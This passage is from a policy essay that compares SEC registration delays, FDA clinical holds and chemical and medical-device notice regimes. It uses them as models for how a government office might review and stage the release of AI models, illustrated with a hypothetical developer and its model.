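Liability gives companies another reason to want a review. Investors can sue over a misleading registration statement whether or not the staff have read it, but a comment letter may identify a mistake before anyone buys shares in reliance on it. If the staff first raise the problem after the sale, and the share price has dropped in the meantime, Davis Polk expects that plaintiffs' lawyers may consider suing.

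Companies also fear a stop order, which according to Davis Polk is why they rarely remove the delaying amendment in normal times. The SEC could damage an offering even if it lost the case, since few investors would want to buy shares while the regulator was publicly questioning the prospectus.

Delaying amendments relieve the staff of the pressure to finish every review in twenty days. They can read filings in order and ask a second and third round of questions. They can also reserve formal proceedings for companies that will not cooperate, since writing a letter takes far less work than preparing for a hearing.

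The arrangement therefore suits both sides most of the time, but it means that a company usually has to wait for the SEC to act before it can sell. Congress included acceleration so that a company could sell before the twentieth day. Once a delaying amendment is in place, acceleration becomes the ordinary way to sell at all, and the staff can hold up an offering by not answering the request. Merging companies make a similar concession through timing agreements, but usually only after the agencies have found something to investigate, whereas securities issuers make theirs before anyone at the SEC has read the filing.

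The arrangement is still not quite a licence, because a company that loses patience can start a new twenty-day count without anyone's permission. The SEC would then have to issue an order or let the sale proceed.

### The Carlyle clause

The Carlyle Group, a private equity firm, showed the limits of that right when it prepared to go public in 2012. An amended registration statement that January included a clause requiring investors to take legal claims to private arbitration instead of court. Such clauses can also prevent class actions, in which many investors sue together. The staff resisted, and Carlyle dropped the clause before it sold its shares.

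Carlyle had put the clause in the document, so the dispute was not really about disclosure. If Carlyle had kept the clause and let the twenty days run, the SEC would have had to explain in a formal proceeding what was false or missing. Carlyle might well have won, but with bankers and investors waiting, it would probably have lost more from the delay than the clause was worth.

The staff did have a legal argument. The Securities Act voids any term by which an investor waives compliance with it, and in 1953 the Supreme Court held that this provision protected the right to go to court. The Court overruled that decision in 1989. The staff's position became harder to defend in 2013, after Carlyle had given way, when the Court enforced an arbitration agreement even though pursuing a single claim would have cost more than the claimant could recover.

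The SEC abandoned the position in September 2025, when its *Acceleration of Effectiveness of Registration Statements of Issuers* (2025) announced that arbitration clauses would no longer affect decisions on acceleration and that the staff would look at whether companies disclosed them adequately. The SEC reasoned that the "public interest" in section 8(a) covers only matters that Congress has assigned to it, and that federal securities law does not override the federal policy in favour of arbitration. The commissioners approved the statement three to one, according to Weil's *The SEC's New Policy Statement Regarding Effectiveness Of Registration Statements* (2025).

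The SEC will no longer use the timing of an offering to keep the clauses out, but the statement does not guarantee that they are valid. Delaware, for example, changed its corporate law in 2025 in a way that may forbid them in company charters and bylaws.

Carlton Fields' *SEC Rearranges Score for Declaring Registrations Effective* describes the earlier practice as "long-standing and opaque" and notes that the SEC had never made it formal policy. This informality was a serious problem for companies, which could not read the rule in advance and had no order to challenge if they gave in. The practice ended because the commissioners changed their view, at least 13 years after it shaped Carlyle's offering.

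On the same day, the SEC made the staff's approvals harder to interrupt. Until then, a decision to accelerate went on hold automatically if one commissioner voted to review it or an aggrieved person gave notice of a petition. The full Commission now decides case by case whether to impose a hold. The SEC explained in the Federal Register (2025) that companies often start selling as soon as a statement takes effect, so an automatic hold could leave some investors owning shares in an offering that had stopped halfway.

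### What happened when the SEC closed

Funding for much of the federal government lapsed on 1 October 2025, causing a 43-day shutdown. During the shutdown, the SEC had no staff available to review registration statements or declare them effective, so a company with a delaying amendment could either wait indefinitely or go back to the statutory clock.

The SEC made the second choice easier. In guidance issued on 1 October, it accepted that companies could remove their delaying amendments and let the twenty days run. On 9 October the staff added that they would not recommend enforcement action against a company that left out the pricing information covered by Rule 430A, according to Goodwin's *SEC Division of Corporation Finance Updates Guidance* (2025). A company could now file with a price range, wait for the statement to take effect, and then settle the final price within 15 business days.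 The staff urged companies with unanswered comments to make the necessary changes first, and reserved the right to ask for amendments later.

Navan, which sells travel and expense software, filed publicly on 22 September and planned to start its roadshow, a series of presentations to investors, in early October. Before the guidance changed, IFR's *Navan to seek automatic IPO effectiveness* called the twenty-day route "restrictive and risky" and a surprising choice for a technology company, because Navan would have to fix its terms in advance. The new guidance removed most of that difficulty, and the next day, 10 October, Navan filed an amendment with a price range. Its statement took effect without SEC action, and it priced its IPO at the end of the month.

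If the government had reopened during those twenty days, the staff could have sent new comments while Navan was presenting to investors, and a substantial amendment would have restarted the clock. Navan's lawyers had prepared for a surprise reopening, according to Cooley's *How Navan's IPO Stayed the Course* (2025).

For *Taking the Plunge* (2025), Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee searched filings on the two main forms for new offerings, one for American companies and one for foreign ones. Between 1 October and 6 November, they found 132 filings that companies had chosen to let take effect automatically.

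| Type of offering | Filings |
|---|---|
| Resales by existing shareholders | 51 |
| Traditional IPOs | 30 |
| SPAC IPOs | 20 |
| Further sales by companies already public | 10 |
| Direct listings, in which a company lists without a traditional IPO | 2 |
| Other, including equity lines | 19 |

During the 34-day shutdown of 2018–19, they found only 23 such filings and knew of none that had taken effect. The two periods were almost the same length, so length does not explain the difference. The pricing relief may have helped, as may the SEC leadership's public endorsement of the route, but the counts can't show how much either contributed.

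Even in 2025, the great majority of companies using these forms kept their delaying amendments. Those that removed them had often been through much of the review already. About 73% of the 132 filings were amendments to earlier ones, and the IPOs tended to come from companies that had made good progress with SEC staff before the shutdown. Davis Polk wrote on 27 October that it knew of no IPO team willing to launch without any review or with many comments outstanding. The episode therefore provides little evidence about whether offerings would be worse without the SEC's comments.

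Companies also needed the cooperation of other parties. Nasdaq said it would consider listing a company with outstanding comments only in limited cases, where the company had substantially completed the comment process and clearly dealt with what remained. It would also consider whether the company's lawyers and auditor were willing to confirm this. An auditor has to consent to the use of its opinion in the filing, and underwriters worry about their own liability. A company may therefore be legally free to sell on day 20 but unable to find an exchange, auditor or underwriter willing to take part.

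A developer that wants to publish model weights depends on far fewer outside organizations than a company selling securities does. It needs somewhere to host the files, but no underwriter, auditor or stock exchange. If an AI office's deadline passed, the office could not count on private firms to delay the release.

When the SEC reopened on 13 November, it let the twenty-day periods already running finish. A company that wanted its registration statement to take effect sooner could restore its delaying amendment and ask for acceleration. The staff also reminded companies that the usual liability rules covered registration statements that had taken effect automatically, according to the guidance reproduced in Morrison (2025), *Corp Fin Publishes Post-Shutdown Guidance on Registration Statements*. The staff began to process, in order, the more than 900 registration statements filed during the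 shutdown. Although the SEC gave priority to IPOs, the backlog and the holidays made new listings unlikely before 2026, according to a Bloomberg report cited in PYMNTS's *SEC Staff 'Working Expeditiously' on Filings After Government Shutdown*.

The shutdown showed that the statutory default still works. If the same agency had run a licensing system, Navan could not have gone public until the staff returned. But companies used the default in large numbers only when the staff were absent and had said in advance that they would tolerate this.

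In May 2026, the SEC proposed to bring its rules into line with ordinary practice. A registration statement would carry an automatic delay unless the company opted into the twenty-day clock, according to the law firm SRFC (2026). Companies would no longer need to add a paragraph to avoid the clock.

### What a company may do while it waits

A company does not have to stand still during the wait, because the Act separates offering securities from selling them.

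| Stage | What the company may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Before filing | Prepare the offering, send the staff a confidential draft, sound out certain large investors | Offer the securities to the general public |
| After filing, before effectiveness | Circulate a preliminary prospectus, hold a roadshow, collect indications of interest | Complete any sale |
| After effectiveness | Sell, with a final prospectus | Continue selling if the SEC issues a stop order |

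The SEC has relaxed the first stage over time. Smaller "emerging growth companies" could already ask certain investors whether a planned offering interested them. The SEC's *Solicitations of Interest Prior to a Registered Public Offering* (2019) proposed extending this to all issuers, and the SEC adopted the change later that year. The second stage also includes a waiting period. A company going public must publicly file its registration statement at least 15 days before the roadshow starts, which gives investors and journalists time to read it before the sales pitch begins.

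This arrangement makes the delay less of a burden for the company, which can test demand and work out a price while the staff review its filing. It also puts the strictest limit on sales, the step that is hardest to undo. If the staff find a serious error, an investor who has only expressed interest can walk away, but one who has already paid may have to sue to get the money back.

A rule on AI releases could divide a launch in a similar way. While the government office examined Heron, Northfield might be allowed to give outside testers access to a hosted copy, which it could switch off, but not to publish the weights. An offer of shares does little harm until somebody buys, whereas a tester could misuse a dangerous model at once, so the middle stage would need limits on who could use the model and for what.

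### Companies that do not have to wait

Some registration statements take effect as soon as the company files them. Under eCFR's *Immediate effectiveness of certain registration statements and post-effective amendments*, these include the form for shares that a company issues to its own employees. The more important exemption covers "well-known seasoned issuers", a category the SEC created in 2005 for large companies with an established record of public reporting.

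Such a company can file an automatic shelf registration, a general registration statement that takes effect immediately and lets it sell securities whenever it chooses over the next three years. To qualify, it needs, among other things, at least $700 million of shares in public hands or $1 billion of registered debt, according to Mondaq's *SEC Proposes Sweeping Registered Offering Reform and Filer Status Simplification*. The SEC excludes companies with certain recent legal violations. A qualifying company may also speak to investors about an offering before it files.

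The exemption makes sense because a large listed company already publishes regular financial reports, which analysts and investors study closely, so a prospectus for its next bond adds fairly little to what they know. Exempting the company also gives the staff more time for newcomers.

In May 2026 the SEC proposed to rely less on a company's size when deciding whether its registration takes effect automatically. Eligibility would depend on a stock exchange listing and 12 months of timely reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *SEC Proposes Significant Registered Offering Reform*. About 74% of companies that report to the SEC would qualify, according to Cooley's *SEC Proposes Broad Expansion of Shelf Registration Access and Capital Markets Efficiencies* (2026). Most public companies could then sell securities immediately, and the SEC would have to find more of the problems after the securities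 had reached investors. Critics were still urging the SEC to withdraw the plan at the end of October 2026.

A size test would favour the largest AI developers, which are also the most likely to train the most dangerous models. A test based on past filings would show whether a developer reports honestly and on time, but it would be a poor guide to what its next model can do. Northfield could have released ten harmless models before Heron and described each accurately. Securities regulators can accept some mistakes by trusted filers because a stop order halts further sales and investors can sue for their losses, but neither remedy would retrieve published weights. A good record might therefore justify a shorter form or a faster review for an AI developer, but a new model with much greater abilities would still have to wait.

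## How do drug trials let testing begin without an approval?

US drug law lets a company test a new drug in people before it may sell the drug, much as securities law lets a company offer shares before it may sell them. To start testing, the company files an investigational new drug application (IND) with the FDA and waits 30 days. If the FDA does not object in that time, the trial may begin. Selling the drug requires the FDA's approval, a requirement that Congress tightened after the thalidomide disaster, so the company may not sell it if the FDA does not respond.

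The sponsor of a drug trial, meaning the company, university or person responsible for it, gives notice, and the drug then becomes exempt from the approval requirement for the purposes of the trial. This notice is called an "Investigational New Drug Application", which causes confusion because "application" suggests a request for permission. The FDA's rules, in eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, treat the term as a synonym for "Notice of Claimed Investigational Exemption for a New Drug", which describes the mechanism better.

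### The filing and the thirty days

An IND contains a plan for the coming year, a protocol (the design of the study) for each planned trial, details of how the sponsor makes the drug, and the results of animal and laboratory tests. The sponsor must conclude from those results that the trial is reasonably safe, name the people who reached that conclusion and state their qualifications. How much evidence the sponsor needs depends on the novelty of the drug, the known risks and the stage of testing. The protocol for a first trial can be little more than an outline, except for the parts critical to safety, such as blood tests.

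The wait starts when the FDA receives the filing, and the FDA must tell the sponsor that date in writing. Officials can end the wait early, but the rules don't let them extend it. If they still have doubts on day 30, they must either stop the trial or let it start.

An institutional review board, an ethics committee that protects the people in the trial, must also approve each study before it begins. So every drug trial needs approval, though usually not from the FDA. US law requires no comparable committee for an AI release.

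### How a clinical hold works

The FDA objects by imposing a clinical hold, an order that delays a proposed trial or suspends one already under way. A full hold covers every trial under the IND. A partial hold covers only some of them, or part of one protocol, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). When the FDA suspends a trial, the sponsor may not recruit anyone new, and patients already taking the drug should stop unless the FDA decides that continuing is safer for them.

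The rules list the grounds. The FDA may hold a first-stage trial if

- it would expose people to an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury;
- the doctors running it are not qualified;
- the brochure that tells those doctors about the drug is misleading or materially incomplete;
- the filing does not contain enough information to assess the risks; or
- it tests a treatment for a life-threatening disease but shuts out men or women who could have children, because of a possible risk to fertility or offspring.

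For later stages, the FDA may also object that the trial's design is clearly unable to meet its stated aims.

The ground about missing information is important because it lets officials stop a trial when the sponsor has not given them enough information to judge the drug, even if they cannot show that it is dangerous. FDA's *IND Application Procedures* gives examples for each kind of ground. One is animal data that do not support the planned dose. Another is a plan to dose all the volunteers at the same time with a drug that could cause a sudden, unpredictable reaction.

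Unlike the merger agencies, the FDA does not need a court order to impose a hold. The official in charge of the relevant review division can do it by telephone. Unless patients face immediate and serious risk, officials must first try to settle the problem with the sponsor. They have up to 30 days after imposing the hold to explain it in writing, so the sponsor may have to comply for a month before seeing the full reasons.

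Once the FDA imposes a hold, its silence no longer lets the trial start. The sponsor needs explicit permission, as it would under a licence. Suppose the FDA receives an IND on 2 March 2026. The trial may start on 1 April if the agency does nothing, but an official telephones on 31 March to impose a hold. The written explanation is due by 30 April. The sponsor submits a complete response on 1 June, which gives the FDA until 1 July to answer. If the FDA misses that deadline, the sponsor still may not start the trial.

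Congress wrote the duty to answer into law in 1997, according to the FDA, but a sponsor gains no right to proceed if the agency is late. The FDA usually meets the deadline. Its target is to answer 90% of responses on time, and in fiscal 2024 it answered 263 of 288 (91%) on time, according to its *Performance Report to Congress, Prescription Drug User Fee Act, FY 2025*. The fiscal 2025 figure was 89% at the end of the year, with some answers not yet due.

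A sponsor that disagrees with a hold can ask more senior officials to reconsider, or it can sue. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued in November 2019 over holds on its treatment for two eye diseases, complaining that the FDA had given no warning or reasoned explanation. Pink Sheet reports that the FDA lifted the hold in January 2020. The timing suggests the lawsuit may have helped, but the company's trials remained stopped during the dispute.

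### How often the FDA says no

In fiscal 2013, the FDA's drug centre received 1,410 initial INDs and put 125 of them (8.9%) on hold within 30 days of receipt. Manufacturing problems were the most common reason, followed by problems with the clinical plan and then with the animal tests. Hold rates were similar for companies and academic researchers, and for rare and common diseases. More than half of the held applications became active within a year.

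Newer figures cover only particular kinds of product. RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) reports rates, but not the number of applications they are based on, for the FDA's biologics centre, which handles vaccines and gene therapies. *Analysis of Regulatory Botanical Submission Profile for Cancer Management* covers drugs made from plants.

| Applications | Period | Number | Share put on hold |
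|---|---|---|---|
| Drug centre, all initial INDs | Fiscal 2013 | 1,410 | 8.9% |
| Botanical drugs | Up to 2020 | 739 | About 25%, including withdrawals |
| Biologics centre | Fiscal 2021 | Not given | 26% |
| Biologics centre | Fiscal 2022 | Not given | 22% |
| Biologics centre | Fiscal 2023 | Not given | 13% |
| Biologics centre | Fiscal 2024, to the third quarter | Not given | 8.4% |

The biologics centre's hold rate fell by two-thirds in about three years. Christopher Joneckis, an official there, credited new internal procedures, staff training and earlier conversations with sponsors. If he is right, the hold rate depends on how the agency works as well as on how dangerous the proposed trials are. Some disputes may also have moved to meetings before the filing, so they would not appear in the hold statistics.

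Holds imposed by the drug centre, by contrast, rose from 198 in 2012 to 234 in 2018 and 380 in fiscal 2022. Of the 2022 holds, 259 were full and 121 partial. These totals appear to include trials already under way, so dividing them by the number of new applications would overstate the risk that a new application is put on hold. For scale, the drug centre received 1,960 INDs in 2025, according to FDA's *CDER Drug and Non-Biosimilar Biologic IND Receipts*.

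Even the 8.9% from 2013 is about four times the share of reported mergers that received a second request in fiscal 2025. This is probably partly because a hold takes the agency far less work than a second request, though drug trials and mergers also carry different risks.

The reasons for holds also seem to change once a trial is running. Between 2016 and 2021, companies publicly disclosed 39 holds on cancer drugs in early development, of which 29 concerned toxicity and seven concerned manufacturing. The toxicity holds took a median of 74 days to resolve. This is a small sample of holds that companies chose or had to disclose, so it can't be compared directly with the 2013 figures. But the difference is plausible, because a reviewer can spot an impure ingredient or a missing animal study by reading a file for 30 days, while many harmful effects show up only when people take the drug.

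### Does the wait work like an approval?

Some industry lawyers think the 30-day rule has become more burdensome. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that the agency may start asking questions on day 29, and that answering them can amount to preparing a small approval application. He said officials used to leave questions about whether a drug works until the third phase of trials. He added that some trials never come off hold, even after several rounds of questions.

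By law, a question from the FDA is only advice unless it comes with a hold, so a sponsor could ignore an email sent on day 29 and start its trial two days later. Few sponsors would risk this, because the official who sent the email could impose a hold by telephone. Scheineson offered no figures to support the complaint, and lawyers mostly see the cases that go badly. Peter Marks, who then ran the biologics centre, blamed inexperienced sponsors and filings that lacked key information, but he acknowledged that his staff's workload was also a factor. His acknowledgement supports part of the complaint, since an overworked reviewer who can block a trial alone has a reason to do so when time runs short.

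The 30-day wait is a small part of the delay. Marty Makary, as FDA commissioner, said that the US process could take up to 380 days from a first meeting with the agency to a go-ahead, compared with about 220 in China, according to RAPS's *Makary stresses urgency to approve new treatments quickly* (2026). The US figure is a maximum and the Chinese one seems to be typical, so the real gap may be smaller. Companies spend most of the time preparing the filing. The FDA found that some had been submitting more manufacturing data than a first trial requires, and estimates that they could save 6 to 12 months by sending only what is required.

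In September 2026, the FDA (2026) announced the final design of a pilot programme to speed up first trials. Sponsors work with a qualified research institution and submit parts of the IND as they finish them, so officials can start reading before the whole file is ready. The same approach could suit AI developers, who run many of their tests before a model is final. It would give a government office more time to read without lengthening the formal wait.

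### Exposing more people as the evidence grows

Trials of a new drug usually go through three phases, each with more people than the one before.

| Phase | Usual number of people | What the sponsor wants to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 to 80 | How the body handles the drug, and which side effects appear as the dose rises |
| 2 | Up to several hundred | Whether the drug seems to work against the disease, and its common short-term side effects |
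| 3 | Several hundred to several thousand | Whether the benefits outweigh the risks, and what doctors need to know to prescribe it |

Each trial phase provides evidence needed for the next. Phase 1 must show enough about how the drug behaves in the body for the sponsor to design a sound phase 2 trial, and phase 3 begins only after there is some evidence that the drug works. At the end of phase 2, sponsors can meet with the FDA to discuss whether it is safe to continue and how to design the larger phase 3 trials.

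Sponsors do not need the FDA's permission to move from one phase to the next, and the phases may overlap. Once an IND is in effect, a sponsor can usually begin a new study without another waiting period, after sending the FDA the protocol and obtaining the ethics committee's approval. The FDA relies on its power to impose a hold at any time and on the information sponsors must keep sending it. Sponsors must report an unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction within seven days of learning of it, and other serious new risks within 15 days of deciding that they must be reported.

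Trials grow from phase to phase because larger ones are more likely to reveal rare reactions. Suppose a drug causes a serious reaction in one person in 1,000. The chance of seeing at least one case among n people is 1 − 0.999ⁿ, or about 8% with 80 people, 26% with 300 and 95% with 3,000. A phase 1 trial will therefore probably miss the reaction, but its small size limits how many people an unforeseen danger can harm.

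The sponsor also keeps control of the drug, which it may ship only to the doctors taking part. If the FDA terminates the IND, the sponsor must recall or dispose of any unused supplies. It may not sell the drug commercially or advertise it as safe or effective. With the FDA's written permission, it can charge patients in a trial, but only enough to recover the direct cost of making the drug available.

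### Could an AI release go through phases?

A developer can release a hosted AI model in similar stages. Northfield could give Heron first to 50 vetted testers, then to a few hundred organisations and then to the public. It could record what users do, limit how much they use the model, and switch off access if something went wrong. A government office with a power like the clinical hold could order Northfield to stop at any point.

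The number of users is a poorer measure of risk for AI than for drugs, however. A drug mostly harms the person who takes it, so a trial with 80 people puts about 80 people at risk, but one user of a dangerous model might help cause an epidemic. Users who would do harm are also rare and do not volunteer at random. If one user in a million wanted to misuse Heron, a random group of 3,000 would have about a 0.3% chance of including one. Anyone with bad intentions might also wait for the full release. The early stages would therefore have to rely on experts who try to make the model do harmful things, rather than on counting accidents among ordinary users.

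The comparison with drug trials doesn't hold for downloadable weights, because publishing them gives everyone access at once. Northfield cannot publish Heron's weights to only 80 people and observe the effects. It could send them to a few laboratories under contract, much as a drug sponsor ships supplies to named doctors, but a single leak could make them available to everyone. An office with the power to impose a hold would have to do so before publication.

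Northfield could still run a hosted trial first and publish the weights afterwards. The trial would reveal a good deal about Heron's abilities, but users would be testing it with Northfield's safeguards in place. To learn about the product it plans to release, Northfield would have to let some testers remove those safeguards and retrain the model in a secure setting. Even then, the trial could not cover techniques that outsiders invent later.

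### The argument over an "FDA for AI"

People who call for an "FDA for AI" usually mean the approval that a drug needs before sale, and most of the debate concerns that step. Carpenter and Ezell contributed to this debate with *An FDA for AI?* (2024), written two years before the White House order on early government access to models. Besides the difficulty of defining the product and predicting the harm, they pointed out that AI risks can spread beyond the user and that several parties may share responsibility for a model. They did not rule out approval in the future, and thought that better tests and experience with other kinds of AI regulation could make some of these problems easier to solve.

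*Certified Safe*, from the same year, was more optimistic about licensing. The Cato Institute complained in July 2026 that approval was already being required informally, without a clear standard. The two sides disagree about whether a regulator could set a sensible standard for release, and neither Carpenter and Ezell's conditions nor Cato's complaint settles the question.

A trial stage needs a less demanding standard than final approval. Officials can let a first drug trial begin if they judge the proposed exposure reasonable given what the sponsor already knows, without knowing whether the drug works or whether its benefits will exceed its harms across millions of patients. Deep uncertainty, a strong objection to final approval, is a reason to start small. Defining the product is also less of a problem, since drug sponsors can change a protocol as they go along by filing an amendment.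 A published list of grounds for a hold would meet part of Cato's complaint, although officials could still read "not enough information" broadly enough to cover almost anything.

The objection that harm can spread to people outside the trial is harder to answer. Trials reduce danger by limiting how many people are exposed, which works only if the harm stays with those people. A trial stage would therefore work better for a hosted model whose main risks fall on its users, such as bad medical advice, than for one that could help somebody attack a power grid.

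Partial holds look especially useful for AI. An office worried about publishing Heron's weights could hold that step alone and let Northfield continue the hosted service, so the company could earn money and collect evidence in the meantime. Deadlines for giving written reasons and for reporting serious incidents would also transfer easily to AI.

The incentives would not transfer as easily, because they depend on the final approval. An AI developer that could sell access during every stage would have little reason to finish the tests and would profit from moving to a wider stage as soon as possible. The FDA can let a sponsor start a phase 3 trial without another wait partly because the drug still has to pass a full review before it reaches the market. Without that review, each major widening of access to an AI system would probably need its own filing, results from the previous stage and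 a new waiting period.

The drug rules make an exception to the 30-day wait for some emergency research, in which doctors test treatments on patients who cannot give informed consent. The sponsor must file a separate IND and get the FDA's written authorisation, even if 30 days pass without an objection. People harmed by a published AI model would often be outsiders who had not agreed to any risk either. A hosted test can also hurt outsiders, but the developer can monitor it and shut it down. Legislators who followed the drug rules closely might therefore let a developer begin a wider hosted test if the regulator did not object in time, but require explicit approval before the developer published the weights of a model that could cause mass harm.

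## Which waiting periods turned into approval systems, and why?

Congress has replaced a waiting period with an approval requirement at least three times: for new drugs in 1962, for many medical devices by 1990, and for new chemicals in 2016. Under the original laws, a company could go ahead if the government did not object within 60 or 90 days. The FDA oversaw drugs and devices, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversaw chemicals.

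| Feature | New drugs (1938) | New chemicals (1976) | Medical devices (1976) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Shipping a new drug across state lines | Making or importing a new chemical, or starting a significant new use of one | Selling a device outside the highest-risk class |
| Filing | Safety studies, ingredients, manufacturing methods, samples and labels | Identity, uses, likely exposure and any health data the company has | Notice of the device, compared with one already on sale |
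| Start of the clock | Filing | Receipt of the notice | Receipt of the notice |
| Extension | Up to 180 days after filing | Up to 180 days in total | None in the Act |
| Default outcome | Sale allowed from day 60 | Production allowed after day 90 | Sale allowed after day 90 if the device is equivalent to an older one |
| Who must go to court | The company, to overturn a refusal | The EPA, if the company objects to its order | The FDA, to stop a device already on sale |

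### Thalidomide and the sixty-day clock

Congress passed the 1938 drug law after the Elixir Sulfanilamide deaths. Under the text reproduced by the Farm-to-Consumer Legal Defense Fund (2018), an application to sell a new drug took effect on the sixtieth day after filing. Officials could postpone that date in writing to as late as 180 days after filing. To refuse an application, they had to notify the company, offer it a hearing and make a finding, for example that they had too little information to tell whether the drug was safe. The company could appeal to a federal court, but an appeal did not by itself allow it to sell the drug.

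On 12 September 1960, the William S. Merrell Company applied to the FDA to sell thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women in other countries took for morning sickness. The application seemed routine because it came with glowing reports from Europe, writes the historian Warsh (2018), and the FDA gave it to its newest medical officer, Frances Kelsey. She reviewed it with a chemist and a pharmacologist, and the three found it "incomplete in many respects", according to WETA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey* (2026).

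Kelsey wrote to Merrell on 10 November, one day before the application would have taken effect. The letter listed gaps in the animal and human studies and the lack of work on long-term safety. It gave the FDA another 60 days without approving or rejecting the drug, according to Scientific American's *Was Thalidomide Safe?*. Kelsey kept asking for evidence, and the waiting period restarted several times, according to WTOP's *She stood between a dangerous drug and a generation of American babies* (2024).

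These restarts got around two limits in the law. The 180-day cap did not apply to incomplete applications, and Merrell had no order to appeal because Kelsey never formally refused the drug. Writing a letter was also far less work than holding a hearing. Merrell could only complain. It telephoned Kelsey repeatedly, went to her superiors and called the criticisms "slightly libelous", according to Discover's *The Heroine of the FDA*. Drug companies of the time considered "open-door access" to FDA officials their right, according to UChicago Medicine's *How a courageous physician-scientist saved the U.S. from a birth-defects catastrophe*.

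Thalidomide came off the market in Germany in November 1961, after doctors had linked it to severe birth defects. Merrell withdrew its American application four months later. The application had been pending for about 18 months, three times the longest period the statute allowed.

Kelsey may have saved thousands of people from death or lifelong disability, according to FDA's *Frances Oldham Kelsey*. But this depended on one reviewer meeting a deadline, and if she had written two days later, Merrell could already have started selling thalidomide. To stop the sales, the government would have had to offer a hearing and then find either new evidence of danger or a false statement in the application. The wait also covered only commercial sale, and Merrell had already supplied the drug to many American doctors under the law's research exemption.

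The near miss helped to pass a drug bill that was already before Congress. The 1962 amendments (U.S. Congress) required companies to show that a drug works, in addition to showing that it is safe. They also reversed the default outcome. Under the 1938 wording, nobody could ship a new drug unless an application was "effective", which could happen simply because 60 days had passed. The current wording of U.S. Congress' *P.L. 75–717* (1938) requires "an approval of an application", which only the FDA can give.

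### New chemicals after 2016

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 required companies to notify the EPA at least 90 days before making a new chemical. The agency did not have to reach any conclusion about the chemical. The company could start production when the period ended unless the EPA had found an unreasonable risk, according to EPA's *Updates to New Chemicals Regulations Under the Toxic Substances Control Act (TSCA)* (2024). If the EPA proposed to restrict a chemical and the company objected, the agency generally had to ask a court for an injunction.

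Since the 2016 amendments, the EPA has had to make one of five findings on every notice before production can begin. If it finds that the chemical is "not likely to present an unreasonable risk", the company may go ahead. The other four findings require an order, which usually sets conditions such as protective equipment for workers or limits on releases into water. EPA (2024) reports that before 2016 it had made formal findings on about 20% of notices, so the amendments required about five times as many findings for the same number of notices.

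Congress kept the 90-day deadline, which the EPA can extend to 180 days, but gave the agency little reason to meet it. If the EPA is late, it usually has to refund the company's fee, but it must still make its finding, and the company must wait until it does.

In reviews completed from 2017 to 2022, the EPA typically made its finding within 90 days less than 10% of the time, according to *New Chemicals Program* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Of 453 notices under review on 28 May 2026, 416 had passed the 90-day mark and 307 had been pending for more than a year, according to the American Chemistry Council's *The TSCA Backlog* (2026). The council represents chemical companies and wants faster reviews, but the law firm Beveridge & Diamond also reports a long queue. Its *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) puts the backlog at 571 submissions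 on 1 June, down from 584 in January. That total is probably higher than the council's because it includes other types of filing.

The EPA received 154 new-chemical notices in fiscal 2025 and completed 135, of which 21 were withdrawn or invalid, according to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell. At that pace, clearing the backlog of 453 notices would take more than three years even if no new ones arrived. The firm also sees signs of improvement. The 18 notices that the EPA both received and decided that year took less than six months on average, compared with the firm's figure of several years for all reviews. But a notice received and decided within the same year can't take more than a year, so the comparison makes recent reviews look faster than they are.

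Companies agree to part of the delay. The EPA often gets an applicant's permission to go beyond 180 days, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump's EPA to Expand Actions to Speed New Chemical Reviews*. This resembles a timing agreement in merger review, but a chemical company has much less bargaining power because, if it refuses, it still can't start production when the deadline passes.

The Government Accountability Office interviewed 19 manufacturers, and 16 reported delays. Eleven said the review had harmed their relations with customers, ten said it had hurt them financially, and six said it gave existing chemicals an advantage over new ones. The sample was too small to represent the industry, and the auditors did not check every claim. An advantage for existing chemicals matters for safety as well as for business, because if a new solvent is less toxic than the one it would replace, each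 month of review keeps the more toxic one in use.

The EPA has since tightened the system through its own regulations. When companies sent in missing information after a review had started, as they often did, the agency used to accept it and let them pause the review period. Under the December 2024 rule, the EPA will instead declare the original notice incomplete and restart the review. The company can avoid this if it shows that it could not reasonably have had the information when it filed, according to AIHA (2024), an association of workplace health specialists. Chemicals made in small quantities had a separate 30-day review, after which companies could proceed by default. The rule now requires the EPA's approval for these too, although Congress had not required it.

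The approval requirement seems likely to last. *The "Blue Tsunami" Brings Both Familiar Shores and Uncharted Waters* (Aidala, 2026) said in November that Congress might renew the EPA's power to charge fees before the end of the year, but would probably not make larger changes to the Act that session.

### How a notice became a clearance for medical devices

When Congress began regulating medical devices in 1976, it deliberately limited the requirement for approval before sale to the highest-risk class. Manufacturers of devices in the other two classes had to notify the FDA 90 days before marketing them, according to the National Academies' *Medical Devices and the Public's Health* (2011). The notice is called a 510(k), after the section of the law that requires it.

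Another part of the same law made it risky to treat the FDA's silence as permission. It automatically placed every new device in the highest-risk class, with some exceptions, as the National Academies explain. The main way to avoid that class was to show "substantial equivalence" to a device that was already on sale before 28 May 1976 or that the FDA had since moved to a lower class. A company that sent in its notice, heard nothing for 90 days and started selling had met the waiting requirement, but it still did not know whether the FDA considered its device equivalent. If the FDA later decided that it was not, the company had been selling a high-risk device without approval.

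FDA's *Premarket Notification Review Program* describes how the agency came to use the notices to settle that question. In 1990, Congress wrote the practice into law by defining a substantially equivalent device as one that the FDA has found by order to be equivalent. The FDA now tells companies that they must receive this order, a letter, before they market the device. The agency calls the letter a clearance, though the filing is still officially a "premarket notification".

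Clearance is still less demanding than the approval that high-risk devices and new drugs need. The manufacturer only has to show that its device is at least as safe and effective as one already on the market, which is usually easier than proving safety and effectiveness from scratch. The default outcome can change without the standard becoming stricter. The two are easy to confuse because Congress changed both for drugs at once in 1962.

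### Is China's registration of AI services a permit?

On paper, China's rules on public AI services are filing rules. The Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, cover services offered to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, its provider must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The Measures refer to 2022 rules that give providers ten working days after launch to file, and the regulator 30 working days to register a complete filing. That filing requirement alone does not impose a wait before launch. An April 2023 draft of the Measures would have required the security assessment before launch, but the final version omitted that wording.

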